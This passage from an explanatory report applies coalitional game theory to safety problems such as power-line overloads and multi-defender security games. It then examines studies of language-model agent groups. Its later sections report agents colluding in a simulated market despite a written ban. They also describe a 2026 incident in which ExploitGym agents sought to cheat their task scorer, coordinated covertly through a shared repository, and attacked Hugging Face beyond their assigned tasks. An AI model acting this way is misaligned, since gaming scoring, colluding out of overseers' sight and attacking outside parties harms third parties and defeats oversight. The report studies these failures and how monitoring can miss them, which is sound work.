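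Heal and Kunreuther showed in *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006) that "increasing differences" is a sufficient condition for tipping. Here, this means that the benefit of protecting oneself grows as others do the same. A modeller can test for it by adding agents to a coalition one at a time and checking whether an outsider's gain from joining grows. Kunreuther and Heal treat vaccination as a different kind of problem, because other people's vaccinations lower a person's risk of infection and so can weaken the reason to get vaccinated.

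The power line example combines both patterns. When safety is worth 3.5 and nobody is throttling, B's commitment gives C and D each a reason to join, because either can then complete a sufficient coalition. Once D joins, C no longer has a reason to join. B can therefore start the process, but risks C and D each waiting for the other.

### Payments

Payments can persuade an agent to join even when its cost exceeds its benefit. When safety is worth 3.5, A would lose 0.5 by protecting the line alone. If B pays A 1 unit to throttle, A ends up with 0.5 and B with 2.5. B would get only 0.5 by throttling with D. The arrangement is stable if B pays only when A throttles and A throttles only when B pays.

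Payments among the members cannot stabilise every coalition. The members' total payoff must be at least the sum of what each could get by being the only one to leave. Suppose safety is worth 5 to each agent and the operator wants B, C and D to throttle, so that the line survives if either C or D fails. Their total payoff is 15 − 6 = 9, after subtracting the cost of throttling. C and D could each get 5 by leaving, while B would get 0 because the line would fail without it. These payoffs add up to 10, so the operator has to contribute at least 1. To keep all four agents throttling, the operator would have to contribute 10, the full cost of their effort.

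Finus reports what payments achieve in a climate model with twelve world regions. The table gives emission cuts relative to business as usual, and the value to the world in billions of US dollars over a century:

| Arrangement | Members | Emission cut | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none | 4.6% | 1,960 |
| No payments, newcomers need unanimous consent | energy exporters, China | 5.2% | 2,190 |
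| Members share gains in proportion to emissions, anyone may join | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 8.6% | 3,418 |
| All regions cooperate (not stable) | all twelve | 21.4% | 6,031 |

Without payments, no coalition is stable if anyone may join. Cooperation imposes large costs on regions where cutting emissions is cheap, such as China, and mainly benefits regions that suffer most from climate change. Letting members refuse newcomers helps because a newcomer can increase the burden on existing members until they leave. Payments help more, but the best of the six sharing rules that Finus compares achieves only about 36% of the possible gain. The two rules based on current income and emissions do better than the four based on ideas of fairness because they give rich regions a large enough share of the gains to persuade them to join.

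### Penalties and conditional commitments

A penalty works if the expected fine is at least as large as the cost of compliance. If the operator's meters catch half of all violations, the fine has to be at least 8 to make A throttle and at least 2 to make D throttle. The fine also has to apply to outsiders, because fining only members would give agents a reason not to join.

Kunreuther and Heal consider fines, subsidies, third-party inspections and insurance as ways to make agents account for the risks they impose on others. They warn that private insurance and liability may not produce an efficient result, so regulation, taxes or coordination by an industry association may be needed. Liability can fail in linked networks, for example, because a victim may be unable to prove which partner passed on an attack.

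When agents hesitate only because they fear acting alone, a conditional commitment can be enough to get them to join. If safety is worth 3.5, B could sign an agreement to throttle that takes effect only once C or D also signs, so B risks nothing by signing first. However, this doesn't settle whether C or D should sign, and each would prefer that the other did. The members also need a reliable way to verify that the condition has been met, or B may start to throttle alone.

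A stricter condition can remove the incentive to leave. Suppose safety is worth 5 and all four agents agree to throttle only as long as they all do. Each member is then decisive and does better by staying. But if D leaves anyway, the agreement requires the other three to stop throttling and overload the line, although they could keep it safe without D. They would do better to keep throttling, and D may expect them to. If they carry out the threat, the agreement causes the failure it was meant to prevent. A penalty that leaves the safe policy in place, such as a fine or the loss of some other service, avoids this problem.

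### Repeated play

Agents who repeat the game can share the burden without threats. When safety is worth 5, A could throttle on odd days, and B and D on even days. Each day's coalition is stable on its own, so no agent gains by skipping its turn as long as the schedule continues. On average, A receives 3 per day, B 3.5, C 5 and D 4.5. A does better than it would by protecting the line every day, but C still contributes nothing.

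To keep a spare member, the agents need to punish desertion. Suppose safety is worth 3.5, B, C and D throttle, and they agree that if anyone deserts, nobody will throttle again. C receives 1.5 a day by staying. By leaving, it would receive 3.5 once and nothing afterwards. If a payoff tomorrow is worth δ times the same payoff today, C stays when

1.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.5,

or when δ is at least 4/7, about 0.57. D needs only 2/7, because throttling costs it less.

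These figures assume that the agents would carry out the punishment. After C deserts, B and D would both gain by protecting the line together, so they have a reason to forgive C at once. Barrett's second model addresses this by allowing only agreements that the countries would not want to renegotiate after a violation. Its results for large groups are as pessimistic as those of his first model.

Miller and Watson showed that a coalition's threats and promises to outsiders cannot extend beyond its next renegotiation. They also explain that the coalition can still discipline its own members by giving part of one member's share to the others. This punishment leaves the total unchanged, so the members have no joint reason to cancel it. The threat of punishment makes members keep their promises to pay outsiders, but its strength is limited, and the coalition has to divide it between motivating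 members and motivating outsiders.

Their model takes membership as given, but its formulas can also be used to work out whether an outsider would want to join. In one example, two of three identical countries form a coalition. If they care enough about the future, each member makes an effort of 1 to cut emissions and pays the third country to make an effort of 1.5. A country that considers only its own interest would make an effort of 0.5. After the payment, each member receives 2 on an equal split and the outsider receives 2.25, which contradicts the draft's general claim that members do better than identical outsiders. In this example, the claim holds only when impatience limits the payments enough to keep efforts well below these levels.

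If the third country joined, each of the three would make an effort of 1.5 and receive 2.25 on an equal split, which is what the third country already gets outside. The two founders would gain 0.25 each, so they could offer it more than an equal share and still be better off. An operator who pays outsiders for safe conduct should also compare what they get outside with what they would get as members, since a generous payment can remove their reason to join.

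## Modelling several coalitions at once

One value per coalition is enough only if the way outsiders are grouped doesn't affect what the coalition can get. On the power line, it does affect what A gets. Suppose again that outsiders' actions are fixed and that a safe line is worth 5 to each agent. If the other three have no agreement, A has to protect the line alone, loses 4 by doing so, and ends up with 1. If B and D have already agreed to throttle, A gets 5 without doing anything. A function of the coalition's members alone cannot give both values, because the coalition is {A} in both cases.

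### Games in partition function form

A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions, some of which may have one member. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, made the value of a coalition depend on this structure. Their function V(S, π) gives the value of coalition S when the agents are divided according to π. If the value of each coalition S is the same for every π that contains it, the game has no externalities, and a characteristic function is enough to describe it.

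A can face five structures:

| How B, C and D are grouped | A's payoff |
|---|---|
| all separate | 1 |
| {C, D} and {B} | 1 |
| {B, C} and {D} | 5 |
| {B, D} and {C} | 5 |
| {B, C, D} | 5 |

Even together, C and D cannot protect the line, so an agreement between them does not help A. The table assumes that a group able to protect the line will do so, and that A steps in if no such group exists. A modeller who uses a partition function therefore still has to make assumptions about what each coalition in the structure does.

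An externality is positive if a merger among outsiders raises a coalition's value, as the merger of B and D does for A, and negative if it lowers that value. For example, two lorries that close up into a platoon may impose a negative externality on a car that has to join the road, by leaving no gap for it.

A group that is thinking of leaving a larger coalition has to guess how the others will regroup. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the usual guesses. Under the alpha and beta conjectures, the outsiders try to minimise the group's payoff. Under the gamma conjecture they all stay separate, and under the delta conjecture they form one coalition. A recursive approach instead works out what the outsiders would do in the game that remains among them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the group assign a probability h(π) to each structure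 and use the average:

V^h(S) = Σ_π h(π) · V(S, π).

Suppose all four agents on the power line form one coalition. They can protect the line at a cost of 4 and share the remaining 16 equally, so each gets 4. If A believes that the other three would still protect the line after it left with probability p, it expects 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from leaving, so it leaves if p is above 3/4. A stays under the gamma conjecture and leaves under the delta conjecture.

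Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that, under positive externalities, the core is not empty if groups give less weight to large outside coalitions as the number of agents grows. They expect such beliefs because coordination is harder with more agents. The theorem covers only games in which coalitions of equal size have equal worth, so it does not apply to the power line. The beliefs may also be wrong, so an agreement based on them may fail once one group leaves and the others see how well it does.

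Externalities also make it harder to measure each agent's importance. An agent that leaves a coalition may stay alone or join another one, and its marginal contribution depends on which it does. *Values of games in partition function form* (Myerson, 1977) adapts Shapley's axioms to games with externalities and derives an extension of the Shapley value.

### When careful coalitions endanger one another

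The coalition structure can affect safety even if every agent means to be safe. Suppose four vehicles use a narrow road without markings, and any two of them may meet from opposite directions, so there are six possible meetings. If all four vehicles keep left, every meeting is safe. If vehicles 1 and 2 agree to keep left while 3 and 4 agree to keep right, four of the six meetings are unsafe, because vehicles from different pairs will meet on the same side of the road.

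Partial coordination can be worse than none. If each vehicle chose its side by coin toss, each meeting would be unsafe with probability 1/2, giving an average of three unsafe meetings. The two pairs might have chosen the same side by chance, so the coalition structure alone does not determine the result. But without knowing the other pair's rule, {1, 2} can guarantee only that its own two members will pass each other safely.

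Throttling is different because each agent's safe action is the same whatever the others do. If B, C and D throttle while A draws its usual 5 units, the load is 8 whether the three form one coalition, split into {B} and {C, D}, or have no agreement. The coalition structure still affects which agents are willing to throttle, but not the load once they do.

A modeller can tell which kind of system this is by checking whether any agent's safe action changes when another coalition switches plans. If it does, the coalitions need a common rule, but they can adopt one without merging. For example, if vehicles 1 and 2 publish their rule and the other pair adopts it, all six meetings are safe.

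### Several defenders and one attacker

*Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, 2021) analyses a safety problem in which the coalition structure matters for another reason. Several defenders protect a set of targets against one attacker, who observes how likely each target is to be guarded and then chooses where to strike. The defenders disagree about which targets matter most, and they cannot compensate one another with money.

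Defender i has kᵢ security resources, such as patrols, and covers target t with probability x_it. Its probabilities add up to at most kᵢ. If the defenders act independently, the probability that at least one of them covers target t is

c_t = 1 − Π_i (1 − x_it).

A coalition can schedule its patrols so that two never cover the same target at once, so its members' probabilities of covering a target add up. Suppose two defenders each have one patrol, which they spread evenly over three targets. If they act independently, each target is covered with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. A joint schedule raises this to 2/3.

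If the attacker strikes target t, defender i receives

c_t · r_i(t) + (1 − c_t) · p_i(t),

where r_i(t) is its payoff if the attack fails and p_i(t) its lower payoff if the attack succeeds. The attacker strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker. More patrols at one target can therefore push the attack towards another. A group of defenders might leave the coalition in order to push the attack towards a target that it cares little about, but whether this works depends on where the remaining defenders then place their patrols.

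Mutzari and colleagues use a version of the alpha-core. After a group leaves, the remaining defenders form one coalition and try to prevent at least one deserter from gaining. A deviation succeeds only if every deserter gains no matter what the remaining defenders do. A coalition structure, together with its patrol plan, is in the core if no group can deviate successfully.

In a stable plan, the attacker is usually indifferent between several targets, and each defender assumes that the attacker will choose the one that is worst for that defender. A defender could then gain by slightly reducing the protection of a target it cares less about, which would break the tie. Mutzari and colleagues therefore use the 0⁺-core, which contains the limits, as ε shrinks to zero, of plans that are stable against deviations that gain at least ε.

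Their main result is that this core always contains a plan for the grand coalition, the coalition of all defenders, and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. They present the proof for games in which patrols are too scarce to cover any of the attacker's preferred targets completely, and state that it extends to the rest. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate the level coverage, which uses all the patrols and makes every covered target equally attractive to the attacker.
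2. Let the defenders contribute one at a time. Each starts with the target where an attack would be worst for it, fills that target up to its level, and moves to the next worst until its patrols run out.
3. Note the last target that anyone fills. This is where the defenders steer the attack, by leaving its coverage very slightly below the level.

Suppose a port company and a railway company have one patrol each, and the attacker values a harbour, a bridge and a depot equally. The port company fears an attack on the harbour most, then the depot, then the bridge. The railway company fears an attack on the bridge most, then the harbour, then the depot. The level is 2/3. The port company gives 2/3 of its patrol to the harbour and 1/3 to the depot. The railway company gives 2/3 to the bridge and 1/3 to the depot, because the harbour is already full. The defenders therefore steer the attack to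 the depot, where it succeeds with probability 1/3.

If the port company now leaves, the railway company only has to keep to its assigned shares. To shift the attack to the bridge, the port company would have to raise coverage at both the harbour and the depot to at least 2/3. This would require 2/3 of its patrol at the harbour and 1/2 at the depot, for a total of 7/6, but it has only 1. The depot requires 1/2 instead of 1/3 because the two companies' patrols may now be there at the same time. The attack therefore falls on the harbour or the depot, with lower coverage than before, so the port company loses by leaving.

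The general proof works the same way. When a group leaves and the rest keep to their shares, coverage drops only on targets to which at least one deserter contributed. If the attack moves to such a target, that deserter does no better than under an attack on the last target filled, because it filled its worst targets first.

Deciding whether the core contains a structure other than the grand coalition is NP-hard even with two defenders. Checking whether one particular group can deviate successfully takes polynomial time, but n defenders have 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. If the defenders fall into λ types, and those of the same type have identical payoffs, the number of combinations to check grows only as 2^λ. With twenty defenders of three types, there are at most seven combinations of types instead of 1,048,575 groups.

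Mutzari and colleagues also prove that no other structure would make every defender better off than a plan in the core. This result depends on the defenders being pessimistic about ties. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) describes two defenders who each get about 2 when the attack falls on a target that neither values highly. If they guarded only that target, the attacker would strike one of two others. An attack on one would give the first defender 300 and the second 1, and an attack on the other would give the reverse. If the attacker chose between them at random, each defender would get about 150 on average, but two pessimists would each expect 1 and refuse to make the change. The 2022 model replaces exact ties with an attacker who strikes the best targets with high probability. An efficient algorithm can still find an approximate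 alpha-core in this model, and the resulting plans remain approximately stable if the defenders have slightly misjudged the attacker's payoffs.

### Whether the others would retaliate

The 2021 paper calls the remaining defenders' response revenge and acknowledges that the threat may not be credible. The proof only requires them to carry on as planned, which is milder than the word suggests, but they may prefer to change their plans. If the port company leaves but keeps its old shares, independent scheduling lowers the depot's coverage from 2/3 to 5/9. The railway company would then do better to move 1/15 of its patrol from the bridge to the depot, which raises the depot's coverage to 0.6. The port company is still worse off than before it left, so in this case the deviation fails whether or not the railway company moves its patrol.

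Players do not always have a self-interested reason to punish a deserter. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which player 1 reaches its goal if both players choose action a. If player 2 switches to b, player 2 reaches its goal and player 1 does not. Player 1 could then switch to b as well, and neither would reach its goal. This threat keeps the original outcome in the worst-case core, even though player 1 would gain nothing by carrying it out.

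Their alternative, the strong core, counts a threat only if everyone who reached a goal in the original outcome would still reach it after the punishment. The original outcome in the example is therefore not in the strong core, because player 1 cannot punish player 2 and still reach its own goal. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the strong core is never empty with two or three players. It can be empty with four, and they found an example by a computer search of small games.

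The remaining defenders may also want to respond but be unable to coordinate. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus examine this in an example with four defenders, who have one patrol each, and six targets that the attacker values equally. Defenders 1 and 2 get 5 or 6 if the attack falls on targets 4 to 6, but only 0 or 1 if it falls on targets 1 to 3. Defenders 3 and 4 have the opposite preferences.

Suppose defenders 1 and 2 leave together and cover each of targets 1 to 3 with probability 2/3. If defenders 3 and 4 coordinate, they can match this coverage at targets 4 to 6, so 1 and 2 cannot be sure where the attack will fall. If 3 and 4 act independently, the highest coverage they can reach at all three targets is about 0.618, and the attack almost always falls on one of those targets. Defenders 1 and 2 can therefore secure a payoff of at least 4 each by leaving. By symmetry, so can 3 and 4.

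No plan gives all four defenders at least 4. If the attack falls on targets 1 to 3 with probability q, defenders 1 and 2 get at most 6 − 5q, so q must be at most 0.4. Defenders 3 and 4 get at most 1 + 5q, so q must be at least 0.6. The core is therefore empty if the remaining defenders cannot coordinate, and the paper states that a similar argument applies to the 2021 model. Defenders 3 and 4 benefit from pushing the attack away from targets 4 to 6, but they lack a joint schedule, which would raise their coverage from 0.618 to 0.667.

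A designer who relies on the alpha-core should therefore check that each group of remaining defenders would still have a working channel and a schedule after the deserters left. If the deserters operate the scheduling system, the remaining defenders cannot carry out their threat, even if they want to.

### Limits on communication

Agents that cannot communicate may be unable to act as one coalition. Roger Myerson modelled this in 1977 with a graph whose links join agents that can communicate directly. A coalition splits into its connected parts, and its value is the sum of the values of those parts. The Shapley value of the resulting game is now called the Myerson value.

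In the keep-left example, let a coalition's value be the number of meetings between its members that a common rule makes safe. The coalition of all four vehicles has value 6. Suppose the vehicles can communicate only by short-range radio, along the chain 1–2–3–4. All four can still agree on a rule, because vehicles 2 and 3 can relay messages. If the link between 2 and 3 fails before they agree, the coalition splits into two pairs, and the total value falls from 6 to 2.

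With radio links between all the vehicles, each has a Shapley value of 1.5. On the chain, the Myerson value is about 1.92 for vehicles 2 and 3 and 1.08 for vehicles 1 and 4. The middle vehicles gain because the common rule depends on them as relays as well as on their own compliance. This is a reason to install a single spare radio in the middle of the chain.

Adding up the values of the parts works for a count of safe meetings but not for a simple game. If the two workers at the leaking pipe could not communicate, the sum would give them a value of 2 instead of 1. In a simple game, the modeller should therefore use the highest value among the parts. The graph also matters only for what the agents still have to agree on. For example, vehicles need no radio to follow a rule that their manufacturers agreed on in advance.

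### The cost of searching every division

To find the best coalition structure by brute force, the modeller has to evaluate every way of dividing the agents. The number of divisions grows much faster than the number of coalitions:

| Agents | Coalitions | Divisions | Values V(S, π) to specify | Divisions if agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 37 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 115,975 | 562,595 | 42 |
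| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51,724,158,235,372 | about 423 trillion | 627 |

A computer that evaluated a million divisions per second would need about 599 days to check every division of twenty agents into coalitions. If the agents are interchangeable, only coalition sizes matter, and the search is trivial.

If there are no externalities and the aim is to maximise the sum of the coalitions' values, the modeller can avoid most of this work. The best division of a set of agents consists of one coalition and the best division of the remaining agents, so a program can solve small sets first and reuse the answers. For twenty agents this takes about 1.7 billion comparisons. This method fails when there are externalities, because a coalition's value then depends on how the other agents divide.

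If all the externalities are positive, a coalition's value is lowest when all the outsiders are separate and highest when they form one coalition, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out. Two calculations therefore give the limits for each coalition, which are 1 and 5 for A on the power line. For twenty agents, this takes about 2.1 million calculations instead of 423 trillion. The modeller can then discard any structure that could not be the best even if each of its coalitions reached its upper limit.

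### One large coalition or several small ones

The first step is to check whether separate coalitions could choose conflicting plans. If they could, as with the keep-left rule, the agents need either a single coalition or a common rule that every coalition adopts. The common rule is often easier to obtain, because the groups do not have to share their schedules, costs or controllers. A common rule is not enough if the groups also have to coordinate from moment to moment, as the two companies must to avoid sending both patrols to the depot at once.

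Merging coalitions that cannot conflict is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit. In the example with three targets, a joint schedule raises the defenders' coverage from 5/9 to 2/3. The members of a throttling coalition gain nothing similar, so the operator can sign a separate agreement with each. In a large system where danger is local, such as a road network, it may be enough to form a coalition around each junction and fix rules for vehicles that pass from one to the next.

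Separate coalitions can also back each other up. On the power line with fixed actions, {A} and {B, D} can each prevent an overload. If each fails to act on one day in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a hundred. Putting all three agents under one controller that fails on one day in ten would lose this advantage. Keeping both coalitions active requires 8 units of throttling a day instead of 4. Each coalition also has a reason to stop as long as the other continues, so the operator would have to pay at least one of them to stay.

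## Testing the assumptions on groups of language-model agents

A coalitional safety model assumes that members keep to the safe policy and coordinate, that outsiders behave as predicted, and that membership lasts. Groups of language-model agents are good for testing these assumptions because a researcher can restart them with the same instructions and change one thing at a time. Four experimental studies and one serious incident provide evidence on these assumptions, though only one of the studies is about coalitions.

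### Members keep to the safe policy

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 language models on 1,535 two-player scenarios about AI risks. Each scenario is a story with the payoffs of a classic game. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which the defence ministers of two rival states each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. Each state does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both speed up than if both accept limits. Each model played both sides, and a run counted as a success if the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

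| Game | What success usually requires | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both give up a private gain | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | the players avoid both holding firm | 77% | 36–92% |
| Battle of the sexes | both settle on one option, though they prefer different ones | 47% | 23–68% |
| Stag hunt | both take a risk that pays only if the other takes it too | 57% | 20–85% |
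| Coordination | both pick the same option | 80% | 50–92% |
| No conflict | each follows its own interest | 100% | 96–100% |

Across all the scenarios, the models succeeded 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, which come closest to testing compliance, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

The wording of the games also affected the results. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on average. Given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, without the story, the models ended up in mutual defection about 91% of the time. An agent may therefore comply when a task reads like a diplomatic crisis but not when the same task reads like an optimisation problem.

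These were single choices in a text, with no real consequences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Also, the score measures total payoff, which is only loosely related to the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

A member may also ignore explicit instructions to comply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written prohibition holds when breaking it is profitable. Two agents ran competing firms in a simulated market and repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. The firms could earn more by dividing the market between them, at the expense of their customers. The researchers compared three set-ups, with 90 runs of each, using three pairs of identical models and three pairs of different models.

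- In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion.
- In the second, their instructions included a fixed written ban on collusion.
- In the third, a public document listed the violations, the penalties and the ways back to good standing. A program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log.

The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs (45 runs) without a rule and in 5.6% (5 runs) with enforcement. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the study's scale. The program never rewrote the agents' decisions, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the change to the incentives and the public information about enforcement.

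This result matters for models that represent a rule by deleting the transitions it forbids. Deleting them is justified only if the agent stops taking those actions, and giving it the rule may not be enough. A modeller who counts every agent given the rule as a member may greatly overestimate how large the coalition is. However, the experiment covers only pairs of agents in one kind of market, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger groups or to physical dangers.

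### Members coordinate

Agents that want the same outcome can still fail to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, both players do better by choosing the same option, but language-model agents did so in only 47% of scenarios when they couldn't communicate. They did better in the coordination game, where neither option favours one player, but partly because they tended to choose the first option listed. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in a version with explicit payoffs, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points from 85%.

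A shared habit of this kind helps when the safe plan requires everyone to do the same thing, but does harm when members must act differently, such as when two cars must take different lanes. If both cars run the same model and it tends to pick the first lane listed, they will collide more often than if each had chosen a lane by tossing a coin.

In a further experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of various arrangements between the players to the scenarios. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each player, which raised the success rate by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. The mediator existed only in the text, so the experiment does not cover mediators that make mistakes or lose contact with a player.

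### Outsiders keep their behaviour

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, show how a few agents can change what the rest do. In each round of their game, two randomly chosen agents each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. An agent remembers only its own last few rounds, usually five, and does not know it belongs to a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter without central direction.

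The choice of a letter has the same structure as the choice between keeping left and keeping right. To see whether a minority could overturn a settled convention, the researchers started with a group that had agreed on one of two letters and introduced agents that always named the other. All the remaining agents ran the same model. One letter usually attracted the group more strongly than the other, so the number of committed agents needed depended on which letter was in use:

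| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the Llama 3.1 group abandoned the weaker letter by itself.

A fixed-action model would have predicted that no outsider would ever switch. The fixed-policy assumption does better if the modeller includes each agent's memory in the state, because the outsiders' model and instructions stayed the same throughout and only their memories changed. For two of the language models, Ashery and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to choose each letter given each possible memory. A modeller can build such probabilities into the transition function and calculate how the group will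 respond to a given number of committed agents.

The thresholds ranged from none of the group to two thirds of it, so they do not transfer from one case to another. The experiment also used arbitrary letters, and no outcome was more dangerous than another. In a safety problem, outsiders may have their own reasons to resist a convention.

The same effect could let careless or hostile agents pull members away from the safe policy. The committed agents in the experiment could not be pulled away, because the researchers fixed their choice in advance. A language-model agent that merely has instructions to act safely also responds to what it has seen others do, so a modeller should not assume it is equally committed.

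Outsiders can also react by becoming less careful. In chicken, the players crash if neither swerves. When the models learned from a contract or message that the other player would swerve, they often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Similarly, outsiders on the power line might draw more as soon as somebody throttles. An operator should therefore measure outsiders' behaviour again after announcing that a coalition is protecting a system.

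### Membership lasts

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study which groups language-model agents form when each agent can choose its own. They call a division of the agents Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone. The paper's theorems support its experimental results less than they first appear to.

The first theorem guarantees that a stable division exists and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. One of its conditions is that agents can reliably recognise the better of two groups. An agent's choices become unreliable when two groups differ in value by less than ε, and δ is the smallest difference that occurs. The theorem requires ε to be less than δ/2, which was about 0.04 in the experiments. The measured values of ε were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the guarantee does not apply to the agents tested, as Guo and colleagues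 acknowledge.

The second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a stable division. It depends mainly on how consistently an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. With five difficult decisions, ten easy ones and a final factor for whether consistent agents settle down, the bound is

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The experiments produced a stable division in 73.2% of cases, which is consistent with the bound but barely tests it. The factor 0.90 was estimated from the same experiments, and with the theoretical value of 0.38 the bound would fall to roughly 0.15. The calculation also treats the agents' decisions as independent, although the group included two agents running each model.

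In the experiments, six agents formed groups to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two ran GPT-4, two Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The experiments covered 2,400 episodes, each with one question and at most 30 rounds. When the researchers asked the agents only for their preferences, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable division. The figure rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the instructions also told them to compare skills and the overhead of working together. The share of stable outcomes fell as the number of agents increased, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

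"Stable" here means that no agent said it wanted to move. Under the paper's own formula for the value of a group, all six agents do better alone, so the only stable division is six groups of one. For example, the first GPT-4 agent is worth about 0.57 alone, while each member of even the best possible pair gets only about 0.19. The groups that actually formed had 2.1 members on average. The 73.2% therefore describes the agents' stated preferences and does not show that they had no incentive to leave.

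The study also leaves out free-riding, the main reason members might quit a safety coalition. In its model, an agent's payoff depends only on who is in its own group, so an outsider can never benefit from the members' efforts. The study also does not follow a group from one task to the next. A designer who needs a coalition to last for months would have to test it over many tasks, with agents that gain by leaving the work to others.

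### Isolated agents that formed their own group

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately formed an unplanned group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident, based on visits to OpenAI by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository.

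About 1,200 agents used this message board, and in five days they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the program that scored their tasks worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. A model that treated the 1,200 agents as separate would have missed this coordination, which was the most important feature of the system. Some agents also ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. This looks like the opposite of free-riding, although some of these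 agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

Much less is known about the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack. METR reports that the 700 that did join were the vast majority of the agents frequenting the board at the time, so many of the others may have stopped using it by then or not yet arrived. Some may have declined to join. The totals do not show how many agents fall into each group, so they are not evidence that 500 agents resisted.

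The incident also does not show how many agents committed to safe conduct would have been enough to prevent the attack, because nobody varied that number. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts, and their data did not cover all the relevant activity.

### Abstaining and preventing

Refusing to join an attack does not by itself stop it, so a coalition can have a very different value if its members only abstain than if they act to prevent the attack.

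Suppose any one of 1,200 agents could carry out an attack alone. If the safe policy is to abstain, every agent has a veto, and only the coalition of all 1,200 can enforce the safety constraint. If each agent independently abstains with probability 0.999, the probability that nobody attacks is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%.

If the safe policy is to alert an operator, who can always stop an attack in time, one member is enough. Even if each of the 1,200 agents independently raises the alarm with a probability of only 0.01, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, which is more than 99.999%.

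A rule that only forbids actions represents agents that abstain from those actions. To represent agents that stop others from taking them, the modeller has to add actions that affect other agents, such as raising an alarm, revoking a password or shutting down a shared service. An agent might use these added actions by mistake or to disrupt legitimate work. The model should also include the operator's response, because an alarm has no effect if nobody reads it.

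### Copies of one model

Both calculations treat the agents as independent, which is doubtful when they are copies of the same model. Copies in similar situations tend to make similar choices. When Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose any letter of the alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly chose A, even before they had any experience of the game. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of that experiment, a model made its usual choice in a given scenario 92% of the time. If that choice is unsafe, a second copy will probably make it too. This evidence is indirect, because neither study measured how often several copies fail at the same safety task.

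Suppose three copies review every action of another agent, and an objection from any one of them is enough to block it. Each copy misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a dangerous action with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But suppose that in a share w of cases all three respond identically, and in the rest they respond independently. The probability that all three miss is then

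0.1w + 0.001(1 − w).

With w = 0.1, this is 0.0109, about eleven times the figure for independent reviewers. With w = 1, the second and third reviewers add nothing, just as the second car's brakes add nothing at the icy junction.

The error therefore overstates how often a coalition succeeds when its members are supposed to back each other up. It can understate this when every member is necessary. If all three copies have to act correctly and each does so 90% of the time, they succeed 73% of the time when they are independent and 90% when they always respond alike.

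The modeller should count copies of a model that always respond alike as one agent, like several devices under one controller. If the copies respond alike only some of the time, the modeller can add a chance event, such as "this input misleads the model", that happens before the agents act and affects all the copies at once. Using different models may reduce the overlap in responses but can make coordination harder. In *GT-HarmBench*, pairs of different models succeeded 6 percentage points less often on average than pairs of the same model, and most of this drop occurred among the most cooperative models. Different models may also share weaknesses, so the modeller should measure how often they fail together.

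### A test of the whole model

None of these studies compared the predicted value of a safety coalition with the safety it achieved. Ashery and colleagues came closest. They varied the number of committed agents while keeping the outsiders' model and instructions fixed, but their experiment had no unsafe state. A practitioner could make the comparison as follows.

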